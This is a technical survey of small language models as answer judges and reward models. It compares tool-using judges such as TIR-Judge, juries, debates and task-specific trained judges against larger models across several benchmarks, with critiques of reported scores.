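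The training set has about 26,000 examples covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction following, helpfulness and safety. Many of the labels come from programs or known solutions, and others come from people.

One version, TIR-Judge-Zero, learns without a larger teacher, in a cycle:

1. Reinforcement learning trains the original Qwen model with the reward above.
2. The resulting judge makes four attempts at each training prompt. The researchers keep attempts with a right verdict, the correct format and no code errors. If several attempts at a prompt qualify, they keep only one, preferring short reasoning or few programs.
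3. They go back to the original Qwen model and train it to imitate the attempts they kept.
4. Reinforcement learning improves this new model, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The judge thus learns from its own best attempts. Imitation without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains.

A second version, TIR-Judge-Distill, is first trained to imitate about 10,000 successful attempts by a teacher, Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the correctness part of PPE, the version without a teacher scored higher, 76.3% to 71.3% at 4B and 75.7% to 73.0% at 8B. Across all six benchmarks in the main comparison, each 8B version scored higher on three. Training the 8B judge without a teacher took 29 hours on eight H100 graphics processors and cost about $690, compared with $340 with a teacher. The figures below are for the version without a teacher.

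Self-training can also improve a judge that is already accurate, though the gains are smaller. In *J-Zero* (2026), one model writes tasks, another answers them, a third judges the answers, and all three adapt to each other. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.6% to 94.0%.

### Where code helps

The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent on the five parts of PPE's correctness test. In the second column, the untrained Qwen model has the same Python tool as TIR-Judge.

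| Part of PPE | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B with Python | TIR-Judge 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Coding | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 86.5 |
| General knowledge | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 68.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 58.1 |
| Average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 | 74.8 |

TIR-Judge improves on plain Qwen by 22 points in instruction following, 14 in mathematics and 11 in coding, but by only 3 in general knowledge and 1 in science. Its average is slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, though Gemini is much better at judging code. Gemini's average rises to 78.0% when it can also run Python.

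The 4B judge's average is even higher, at 76.3%, but it started from a newer release of Qwen 3 than the 8B judge did, so this doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Some of its 16-point gain from training may come from naming a winner more often. Before training, it scored 35% on the science questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to name one.

Code accounts for only part of the improvement. Ran Xu and colleagues used Qwen with its reasoning mode off, so training could also have taught the judge to reason for longer or more carefully. To separate the two effects, they trained another judge on the same data without the Python tool. It did worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and instruction following, and slightly better on chat and safety.

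Giving an untrained small model the tool barely helps and sometimes lowers its accuracy. Qwen 3 8B's PPE average was almost unchanged with Python, because a gain in mathematics offset losses elsewhere. On IFBench, a test of judging whether answers follow instructions, its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 52.5% when it compared answers and from 55.9% to 27.1% when it scored them one at a time. The main exception was the 4B model, which gained 5 to 6 points on RM-Bench and JudgeBench when it scored answers one at a time.

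Broken code explains little of this. The syntax error rate was about 5% for the untrained 8B model and 1% for TIR-Judge. Perhaps more often, the untrained model wrote code that ran but checked the wrong thing, or used code when reading the answers would have been enough. Larger models can also misuse the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3 points lower on RewardBench when it could use Python, and the researchers found that it sometimes kept running programs until it reached the limit on tool calls.

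TIR-Judge also weakens the case for having small judges score answers one at a time. Both the 4B and the 8B judge did better on all six benchmarks when they compared answers than when they scored them. On PPE, the 8B judge reached 75.7% by comparing and 70.3% by scoring, even though a tie between scores earned half a point. Llama-based judges of the same size had not done better by comparing, so the better method seems to depend on the model and its training as well as on size.

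The judge can also pick the best of several answers. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. It solved 3 problems with a single attempt and 4 when its most common answer was used. When the 8B judge compared the answers in a knockout tournament, it picked a correct answer for 13 problems. The judge helped Qwen 3 32B much less. That model solved 24 problems with a single attempt, 25 with the judge's picks and 26 with its most common answers.

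### The mixed JudgeBench column

On JudgeBench, Ran Xu and colleagues report 72.0% for TIR-Judge 8B and 73.7% for the 4B version, close to DeepSeek-R1 at 73.1%. However, their JudgeBench column mixes two measures. They tested their own judges on each pair in only one order, but some of the scores they copied from earlier papers are position-consistent accuracy.

J1-8B's 42.0%, from Whitehouse and colleagues, is one of these. GPT-4o's 56.6% is probably another, since it matches a score that *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists for one of the judging prompts from Tan and colleagues' original study. The copied figure for DeepSeek-R1 probably follows the same rule.

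If the 8B judge changed its choice on 20% of pairs when the answers swapped places, its position-consistent accuracy would be about 62%. The paper doesn't report that rate, so the apparent tie with DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash is fairer because the researchers ran that model themselves and showed it the answers in only one order, as they did with the 8B judge. Gemini scored 75.4%, three points above the 8B judge.

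### What a larger judge still offers

RM-R1 and RRM are two families of judges that reason without code and come in several sizes. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prompt the judge to classify each request as chat or reasoning. For a chat request, the judge writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them to both answers. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem and then compares the answers with its own solution. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced RRM, whose training set has about 420,000 pairs, 16 times as many as TIR-Judge's.

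The versions in the table started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. All figures are pairwise accuracy in percent. For the JudgeBench scores, the judges saw each pair of answers in only one order.

| Judge | PPE, general knowledge | PPE, mathematics | PPE, average | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B | 67.3 | 91.2 | 66.9 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| RM-R1 14B | 78.8 | 94.5 | 74.0 | 88.9 | 76.2 |
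| RM-R1 32B | 79.8 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 90.9 | 78.4 |
| RRM 7B | 66.5 | 88.0 | 65.4 | 82.2 | 67.0 |
| RRM 32B | 80.5 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 91.2 | 76.0 |
| TIR-Judge 8B | 76.6 | 94.0 | 75.7 | 89.1 | 72.0 |

Increasing the judges' size from 7B to 32B adds 12 to 14 points in general knowledge but only 4 to 6 in mathematics, where the 7B models are already strong. For RM-R1, most of the improvement comes between 7B and 14B.

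TIR-Judge 8B matches the 32B judges on PPE and trails them by 4 to 6 points on JudgeBench. Part of its lead over the 7B judges comes from its newer base model, Qwen 3 8B. Before training as a judge, that model scored 65.5% on PPE and 67.5% on JudgeBench, almost the same as RRM 7B after training.

Only the larger versions of RM-R1 outperform GPT-4o. On average across the RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB benchmarks, the better of the two 7B versions scored 73.9%, GPT-4o 77.7% and the best 14B version 79.6%.

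RRM also tests the effect of reasoning by training a second set of judges, called DirectJudge, on the same data but having them give verdicts without reasoning. At 7B, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code section from 79.5% to 90.0% but lowered it on safety from 85.5% to 80.7%. At 32B, it raised both. Overall accuracy rose by only 2 points at 7B and 1 point at 32B.

### "96% of Claude Opus 4"

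Ran Xu and colleagues write that their 8B judge reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on RewardBench 2. The figure is TIR-Judge's score of 73.4% divided by Claude's 76.5%, but TIR-Judge's score is an average over five categories and Claude's is an average over six.

The sixth category, Ties, contains the questions with several right answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also leaves it out, because it doesn't fit a test in which the judge picks a single best answer. Malik and colleagues report that Claude scored 83.7% on Ties. Without that category, Claude's average is 75.0%, so TIR-Judge reaches 98% of that average.

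| Category | TIR-Judge 8B | Claude Opus 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84.1% | 74.9% | +9.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 45.6% | 41.9% | +3.7 |
| Staying on topic | 89.5% | 86.2% | +3.3 |
| Safety | 82.7% | 89.5% | −6.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 64.8% | 82.7% | −17.9 |
| Average | 73.4% | 75.0% | −1.6 |

The averages are close, but the small model and Claude each lead by a wide margin on some tasks. The small model would be the better judge of algebra homework, while Claude would be much better at catching invented facts.

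The average also gives every category equal weight, although the benchmark has 475 prompts on factual accuracy and 183 in mathematics. Weighting each prompt equally gives 76.6% for TIR-Judge and 80.9% for Claude, a gap of more than 4 points. The 4B judge is weaker than the 8B one. It averages 68.3%, and scores 59.3% on factual accuracy and 62.9% on safety.

Claude Opus 4 is no longer a good stand-in for the best available judge. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B reward model that scores answers without reasoning, came first in the results Malik and colleagues published. It averaged 84.1% over all six categories, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, has since listed a best score of 92.1%.

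Small judges have improved too. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)* page lists 76.3% for CE-RM-4B, a judge from January 2026, and 73.4% for TIR-Judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model, reached 85.0% with reasoning in Subramanian's test, though differences in prompts and scoring may account for some of its lead.

### Why code doesn't supply missing facts

A program can count letters, redo a sum or run an answer's code because everything it needs is in the question and the answers. Checking a fact may require information that isn't there. If one answer dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1648 and another to 1658, Python can compare the two dates with the correct one, but the judge has to supply it. If the judge supplies the wrong date, the program will repeat the mistake.

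The JudgeBench results fit this explanation. TIR-Judge 8B scored about 7 points higher than plain Qwen 3 8B in mathematics and coding and 8 points higher in reasoning. On knowledge questions it scored 66.0%, compared with 65.4% for Qwen, a difference of one pair out of 154.

Longer reasoning also does not help on knowledge questions. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines a fast mode that scores answers directly with a slow mode that reasons, both based on Qwen 3 8B. On JudgeBench, the slow mode was more accurate than the fast mode by 19 points on reasoning questions and 13 points on coding, but slightly less accurate on knowledge, at 61.9% compared with 62.6%.

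Training on suitable data can, however, make up for much of a small model's disadvantage. On factual accuracy in RewardBench 2, GPT-4o scored 56.8%, below TIR-Judge 8B. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.6% with 8 billion parameters, and even its 3B version reached 76.2%. The best 8B reward model trained by Malik and colleagues scored 74.3%, compared with 81.3% for their best 70B model.

These reward models may also rely on clues other than the facts. Some of the wrong answers in the category come from models instructed to insert subtle errors, which could leave traces in the style. The labels are also imperfect, because they depend on two language models agreeing about whether an answer was accurate, and people only spot-checked them. A large judge may therefore score higher because it tends to agree with the models that set the labels.

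Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found evidence of such shortcuts on JudgeBench. The benchmark's knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which answer is right. The score of the Skywork-Reward-V2 version with the most training data fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other 8B Skywork models fell by 5 to 6 points. Wang considers overlap between the training data and the benchmark possible but not proven. A different version leads Malik's table, but the result is still a reason to test any high-scoring reward model on private examples.

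A more direct remedy for missing knowledge is to give the judge documents to check answers against. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does this when training a chatbot to avoid false statements. The researchers collected up to ten web pages for each prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three reliable ones. A language model then compared each answer with the pages and gave a pass-or-fail reward.

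Small judges can learn to check answers against supplied evidence. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a version of Qwen 3 4B trained for this task reached 83.9% accuracy on the paper's own benchmark. The first stage of training allowed prompts of up to 20,480 tokens, and reading that much evidence offsets some of the compute saved by using a small model.

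## Sixteen small judges grading alone, in juries and in debate

The correct answer is the most useful evidence a judge can have. A judge that has it only needs to decide whether a long, freely worded solution reaches it. Laddha and colleagues tested this kind of marking in SLMJury, using 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The study used 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks covering mathematics, school science and general reasoning. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question, which produced 64,824 solutions. Each judge read the question, the correct answer and the solution, then marked the solution correct or incorrect. A program determined whether each solution was actually correct by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the correct one.

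Thirteen judges marked everything twice, once with a one-word verdict of at most 10 tokens and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The other three always reason, so they marked everything once, with the longer limit. The table shows the accuracy of 11 judges in percent. The Phi models come from Microsoft.

| Judge | Parameters | 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 |
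| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7B | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8B | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14B | not tested | 88.2 |

At its best setting, Qwen 3 4B comes within two points of the best 14B judge, and Qwen 3 8B within one.

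These scores look less impressive next to a judge that marks every solution correct, which would score about 68% because that share of the solutions was right. Qwen 3 0.6B gets the same score with a one-word verdict. Qwen 3 8B avoids about two thirds of the errors that such a judge would make.

The three best judges make 60 to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong solution. Since only about a third of the solutions are wrong, these judges accept roughly 20% of the wrong solutions and reject about 6% of the right ones.

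Some of these errors may be faults in the labels. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday activity, six judges from 4B to 14B all score between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoning. This benchmark accounts for about 60% of Phi-4's errors across the study. The judge already has the correct letter and only has to find the letter the solution chose, so Laddha and colleagues' explanation, that HellaSwag demands common sense, doesn't seem to account for the low scores.

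More likely, the scores are so similar because the program extracted the wrong letter from some solutions. If so, even a perfect judge would score about 80% on HellaSwag. The small judges would then be better than the table suggests, but the benchmark couldn't measure how much better a frontier judge is.

The ranking of the top judges also depends on the prompt. Laddha and colleagues tried six extra instructions, such as telling the judge to act as a strict academic reviewer or a supportive teacher. All six raised Qwen 3 4B's one-word score. The best raised it to 89.7%, slightly above Phi-4's score without extra instructions. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when the prompt told it to give partial credit.

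### When a one-word verdict beats reasoning

Reasoning lowered accuracy in mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges tested both with and without it. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell most on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, from 94.5% to 90.0%. That drop accounts for over 90% of its overall loss.

When the prompt includes the answer key, grading a mathematics solution mostly means comparing two numbers, which takes little reasoning. A long chain of reasoning gives the judge more chances to go wrong. Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, and its errors were concentrated among solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the result, despite instructions to look only at the final answer. Jayarao and colleagues found a large gain from reasoning in mathematics, but their judge had no key and had to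 work out which answer was right.

GPT-4 had a similar problem in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), where it marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.627. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge instead of comparing the two texts. When they told it not to "overthink", kappa rose to 0.725, but the same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.

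On general reasoning tasks, 8 of the 13 judges did better with reasoning. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Qwen 3 4B's accuracy there rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues argue that such questions need step-by-step thought, and that ten tokens are too few for it.

That explanation doesn't fit the other Qwen 3 models well. Qwen 3 8B reached 93.8% on WinoGrande with a one-word verdict, and even the 1.7B model reached 85.9%. The 23-point jump seems to come from an unusual weakness in the 4B model's one-word verdicts, perhaps trouble finding the chosen option in a long solution. For the 8B model, reasoning changed accuracy by less than a point on each of the three general benchmarks.

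A short verdict is much cheaper than one with reasoning, but Laddha and colleagues overstate the difference when they put it at nearly 800 times. They assume that reasoning always uses all 8,192 tokens, and they ignore the cost of reading the prompt. A short verdict would be ten times cheaper if the prompt had 500 tokens, reasoning took 1,000 tokens, and an output token cost five times as much as an input token.

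### Good markers can be poor scorers

The same 16 models also gave scores from 1 to 5, this time without an answer key. They scored 1,600 news summaries that experts had already rated and 80 conversations built from the two-part questions in MT-Bench. The table compares their marking accuracy with the Spearman rank correlation between their scores and the reference scores.

| Judge | Marking, best setting | Summaries | Conversations |
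|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 89.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.0% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 88.2% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 87.8% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Phi-4 is the best at marking but ranks ninth at scoring conversations, where Phi-4-Reasoning ranks first. Phi-4-mini marks almost as well as the 14B models, yet its conversation scores are nearly unrelated to the reference scores. A high marking score is therefore a poor reason to trust a small judge with open-ended answers.

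The reference scores for conversations came from two larger models, GPT-oss 120B and Qwen3.5 397B, not from people. Phi-4-Reasoning agrees with those models fairly well (0.57), which might partly reflect habits that reasoning models share. On the summaries, where the reference scores came from people, Phi-4 did slightly better than its reasoning version. The conversation test also used only 80 conversations, so a correlation near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. This makes the order of the leading judges uncertain, but the gap between Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning is probably real.

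Simple agreement would have hidden how weak some judges were. When Laddha and colleagues checked only whether the judge and the reference both gave a conversation at least 4 points, Qwen2.5 1.5B agreed with the reference 70% of the time, but its rank correlation was 0.02.

### Does marking need a large judge?

Laddha and colleagues didn't test a large proprietary model in SLMJury, although they conclude that "reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models". Their largest judge has 14 billion parameters, and they left out GPT-4 because of its cost and because results from a hosted model are hard to reproduce. SLMJury therefore can't show how far small judges are from a frontier judge.

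Other evidence makes the conclusion plausible when the judge has a reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), people checked 800 answers from four frontier models against reference answers. Qwen 3 4B, with reasoning off, agreed with these human graders almost as much as they agreed with each other. The paper also cites a study by Krumdick and colleagues in which small models with a reference answer graded answers to business and finance questions better than larger models without one.

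The gap is much wider without an answer key. In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) gave judges only a question and a solution and asked whether the solution was correct. Their main test used GPT-4o-mini's solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark, chosen so that about half were wrong. A judge that accepted every solution would score about 51%. The table averages the results over algebra, number theory, and counting and probability.

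| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong solutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 85.9% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 84.6% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.6% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.4% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 70.8% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.2% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.4% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 10% |

The small judges accepted nearly all the right solutions but also most of the wrong ones. In SLMJury, Qwen 3 8B judged 94.0% of MATH solutions correctly when it had the answer key. Here, without the key, it judged between 57% and 67% correctly, depending on the subject. The two studies used different solutions, but the difference is far too large for that to be the main reason. A judge without the key has to find mistakes itself, which small judges often can't do.

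JudgeBoard's "large" judges are open models with more than 14 billion parameters, so this comparison doesn't include a proprietary frontier judge either. A judge's performance also depends on more than its size, since Qwen 3 4B beat Llama 3 70B, an older model with more than 17 times as many parameters.

The gap also depends on how hard the questions are. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 3 4B scored 90% and the best large judge 93%. On GSM-Plus, Qwen 3 8B came first with 69%, one point ahead of Qwen 3 32B, though both tests had fewer than 140 solutions. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, none of the judges tested caught more than 28% of the wrong answers in any subject. Using a larger open model didn't help there, as Llama 3.3 70B caught at most 2%.

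Switching on reasoning barely helped the Qwen 3 judges in JudgeBoard. It raised the 4B model's accuracy in algebra by less than a point and lowered it by about four points in the other two subjects. Jayarao and colleagues, however, measured large gains from reasoning in mathematics and code. Their judges could compare a right answer with a wrong one, which may make an error easier to notice. A tight token limit in JudgeBoard could also explain the difference, but the paper doesn't report how many tokens its judges could use.

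### Juries

Combining several small judges might offset the mistakes each one makes. Verga and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as PoLL, a panel of language model evaluators. It combined Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Command R, with 35 billion parameters, is too large to count as small in this report, but the panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo at the prices of the time.

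Each model marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and the panel decided its verdict by vote. The table shows agreement with human markers (Cohen's kappa) on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
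| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but so did Haiku on its own. The panel scored 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on two of the sets and 0.006 lower on the other. Most of its advantage over GPT-4 therefore came from the choice of judges and from GPT-4's weakness with that prompt, not from voting. A panel can still be the safer choice when nobody knows in advance which member will do best.

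Laddha and colleagues found even less benefit. They tested all ten panels of three drawn from their five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, or about 40 of the 64,824 verdicts. The worst panel scored 88.82%.

Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. The actual panels gained almost nothing because the strongest judges mostly misjudge the same solutions. Faulty labels would have the same effect, since all the judges would disagree with a wrong label.

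Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. The measure is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are unrelated, $\bar{\phi}$ is 0 and nine judges count as nine votes. If all the judges make exactly the same errors, $\bar{\phi}$ is 1 and they count as one.

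Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

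The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or combining them with other established methods, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Since these models came from different companies, mixing model families alone is unlikely to stop small judges from making the same errors.

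### Debate

In a debate, judges read each other's reasons and can change their verdicts. In SLMJury, three judges first mark a solution separately. If they disagree, each one sees the others' judgments, criticises them and revises its own. This repeats until all three agree, for at most five rounds, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

Every debate scored lower than its strongest member alone. Three copies of Qwen 3 4B, running at different temperatures, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy with reasoning. A debate between Qwen 3 4B and two weaker models scored 84.5%. Laddha and colleagues found that in 35 to 40% of the cases where the three copies of Qwen 3 4B initially disagreed, the debate led one copy to abandon a correct verdict.

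Bi and colleagues got very different results with their own method, which gives three copies of a model different descriptions of how to reason. For example, one is told to be a "deductive reasoner" and another to verify every step. The copies then exchange evaluations, revise their verdicts and vote. The table gives average accuracy over the same three MATH subjects.

| Model | One judge | Three judges after debate |
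|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 70.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 69.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4 | 69.6% | 68.0% |

All three Qwen 3 models improved a lot with debate, and the 14B version overtook a single Qwen 3 30B judge by about 1.6 points. Gemma and Phi-4 gained little or got worse, so debate doesn't reliably improve small judges.

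Qwen 3 4B gained 13 points from debate in JudgeBoard and lost almost one in SLMJury, probably in large part because only SLMJury gives judges the answer key. With the key, a single judge scores close to the maximum the labels allow, and judges have little to discuss beyond whether two answers match, so debate is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. Without the key, one judge may find a faulty step that the others missed and can then check.

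Extra computation may account for part of JudgeBoard's gain. Each of the three judges writes at least two evaluations, while the single judge writes one. Bi and colleagues don't report how the three judges would have done by voting without debate, so it's unclear how much the debate itself helps. Jayarao and colleagues gained less than a point by combining repeated verdicts from one model, which suggests that voting alone wouldn't produce such a large improvement. A fairer comparison would give a large judge the same amount of computation as the three debating small judges.

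### Reading a verdict from inside the model

A small model may contain more information about an answer's quality than its written verdict shows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave small models a judging prompt and recorded their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers how DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, had scored the same answer. In separating MATH solutions with good logic from those with poor logic, Qwen 3 1.7B's written verdicts had an F1 score of 51%, while the classifier reached 84%. (F1 combines the share of solutions placed in a group that belong there with the share of that group's members that were found.) The method is fast because the small model writes nothing, but the scores measure agreement with DeepSeek-V3, not with human judges or known correct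 answers. Some test sets were also tiny, with as few as 17 examples. The classifiers transferred poorly between two sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen 3 1.7B, F1 was 72% to 93% when training and test problems came from the same set, but 24% to 63% when they came from different sets. Anyone using the method would probably need new scores from a large judge for each new kind of task.

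## Small judges checked against human ratings

A correct answer is enough to judge most mathematics solutions, but tone, tact and storytelling have no single correct answer, so a judge has to match human opinion. Small judges have had mixed results so far. Qwen 3 8B came within 4 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, while J1-8B trailed GPT-4o by 7 points on the human preferences in PPE. Some newer studies instead train a small judge on ratings for the exact task it will do.

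### Where to put an advertisement

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a matter of taste, namely where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. They matched each of 258 real WildChat conversations with a short, relevant ad. They then made four versions of each answer, placing the ad before, early in, late in or after the answer. A language model reworded the ad to fit each position, but the rest of the answer stayed the same.

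In one example, a user asks about the advantages of a travel-booking app, and the ad recommends Expedia. One version puts the ad after the first sentence, and the other puts it after the whole list of advantages.

People compared two versions at a time and answered six questions: which version read more smoothly, which made the ad easier to notice, which kept the answer more useful, which felt more trustworthy, which ad they would sooner click, and which version they preferred overall. They could also call a tie. Every pair appeared once with the ad marked "Sponsored" and once without the mark, which produced 18,576 judgments, one for each question about each pair. Each label therefore records only one person's opinion.

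The paper has two headline scores, one for marked ads and one for unmarked ads. Each is the share of questions on which the judge gives the same answer as the person. A tie is one of the three possible answers, so random guessing would score 33%.

Eight large models judged the pairs with instructions but no examples of human choices. Ai and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 8B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that raises the probability of the verdict a person gave and lowers that of the other verdicts. They trained it on about 80% of the conversations and tested all the judges on the rest. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some judges.

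| Judge | Ad marked | Ad unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, before training | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.0 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| Majority vote of all eight large judges | 47.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B, after training | 50.5 | 55.8 |

The trained 8B judge beats the best single large judge by 2.4 points on marked ads and 5.4 points on unmarked ones. Combining the eight large judges adds almost nothing, as earlier studies found with their juries.

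Before training, Qwen 3 8B was no better than a judge that always answers "B", which would score about 40%. With marked ads, it agreed with 78% of the people who preferred version B but only 20% of those who preferred version A. Training changed these figures to 67% and 49%, so the judge still leans towards B. Most of the improvement came in the first two of five passes through the training data.

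### How much of the lead comes from ties

People called a tie on about a fifth of the questions, and the judges differed most on these. The next table shows each judge's accuracy, in percent, on ties and on preferences. The preference figures are averages of the results for A and B, which were equally common.

| Judge | Preference, ad marked | Tie, ad marked | Preference, ad unmarked | Tie, ad unmarked |
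|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.2 | 3.6 | 60.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7 | 26.5 | 52.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B, after training | 58.2 | 20.5 | 56.4 | 52.5 |

The trained judge's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from cases where people had no preference. When people had a preference, GPT-5.4 matched it slightly more often. This comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.4 because it almost always picks a winner, despite the prompt's instruction to call a tie when unsure. Still, a company that only wants to know which version more people like would have little reason to choose the 8B judge on accuracy alone.

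The result also depends on the question. On overall preference with marked ads, GPT-5.4 scored 55.1% and the trained judge 53.6%. With unmarked ads, the trained judge scored 59.1%, against 55.3% for Kimi K3, the best of the large judges. The trained judge did best at predicting which unmarked ad people would notice more easily, at 70.3%.

The published margin of error, about 1.6 points, is valid only if the roughly 3,700 test items are independent. But they come from about 50 conversations, with several items from each pair of versions, so the true margin is wider. This makes the 2.4-point lead on marked ads less certain than the 5.4-point lead on unmarked ones.

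The prompt told the large judges not to analyse the versions step by step and limited each explanation to fewer than 15 words. They might have done better or worse with longer reasoning, which the experiment didn't test.

### A 1.7B judge trained on one website

An even smaller model can beat large ones if the task is narrow enough. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, trained Qwen 3 1.7B to rate answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service. They wrote 97 questions based on the service's website and had seven small models answer each one, for a total of 679 answers. Human experts gave every answer two sets of ratings, from −2 to 2, on six criteria such as accuracy, clarity and conciseness.

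Wang and Lee measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often the raters use each score. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On an ordered scale like this one, a disagreement between −2 and 2 lowers alpha more than one between 1 and 2.

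| Judge | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B, trained | 0.577 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, trained without the extra data | 0.438 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o | 0.196 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.107 |

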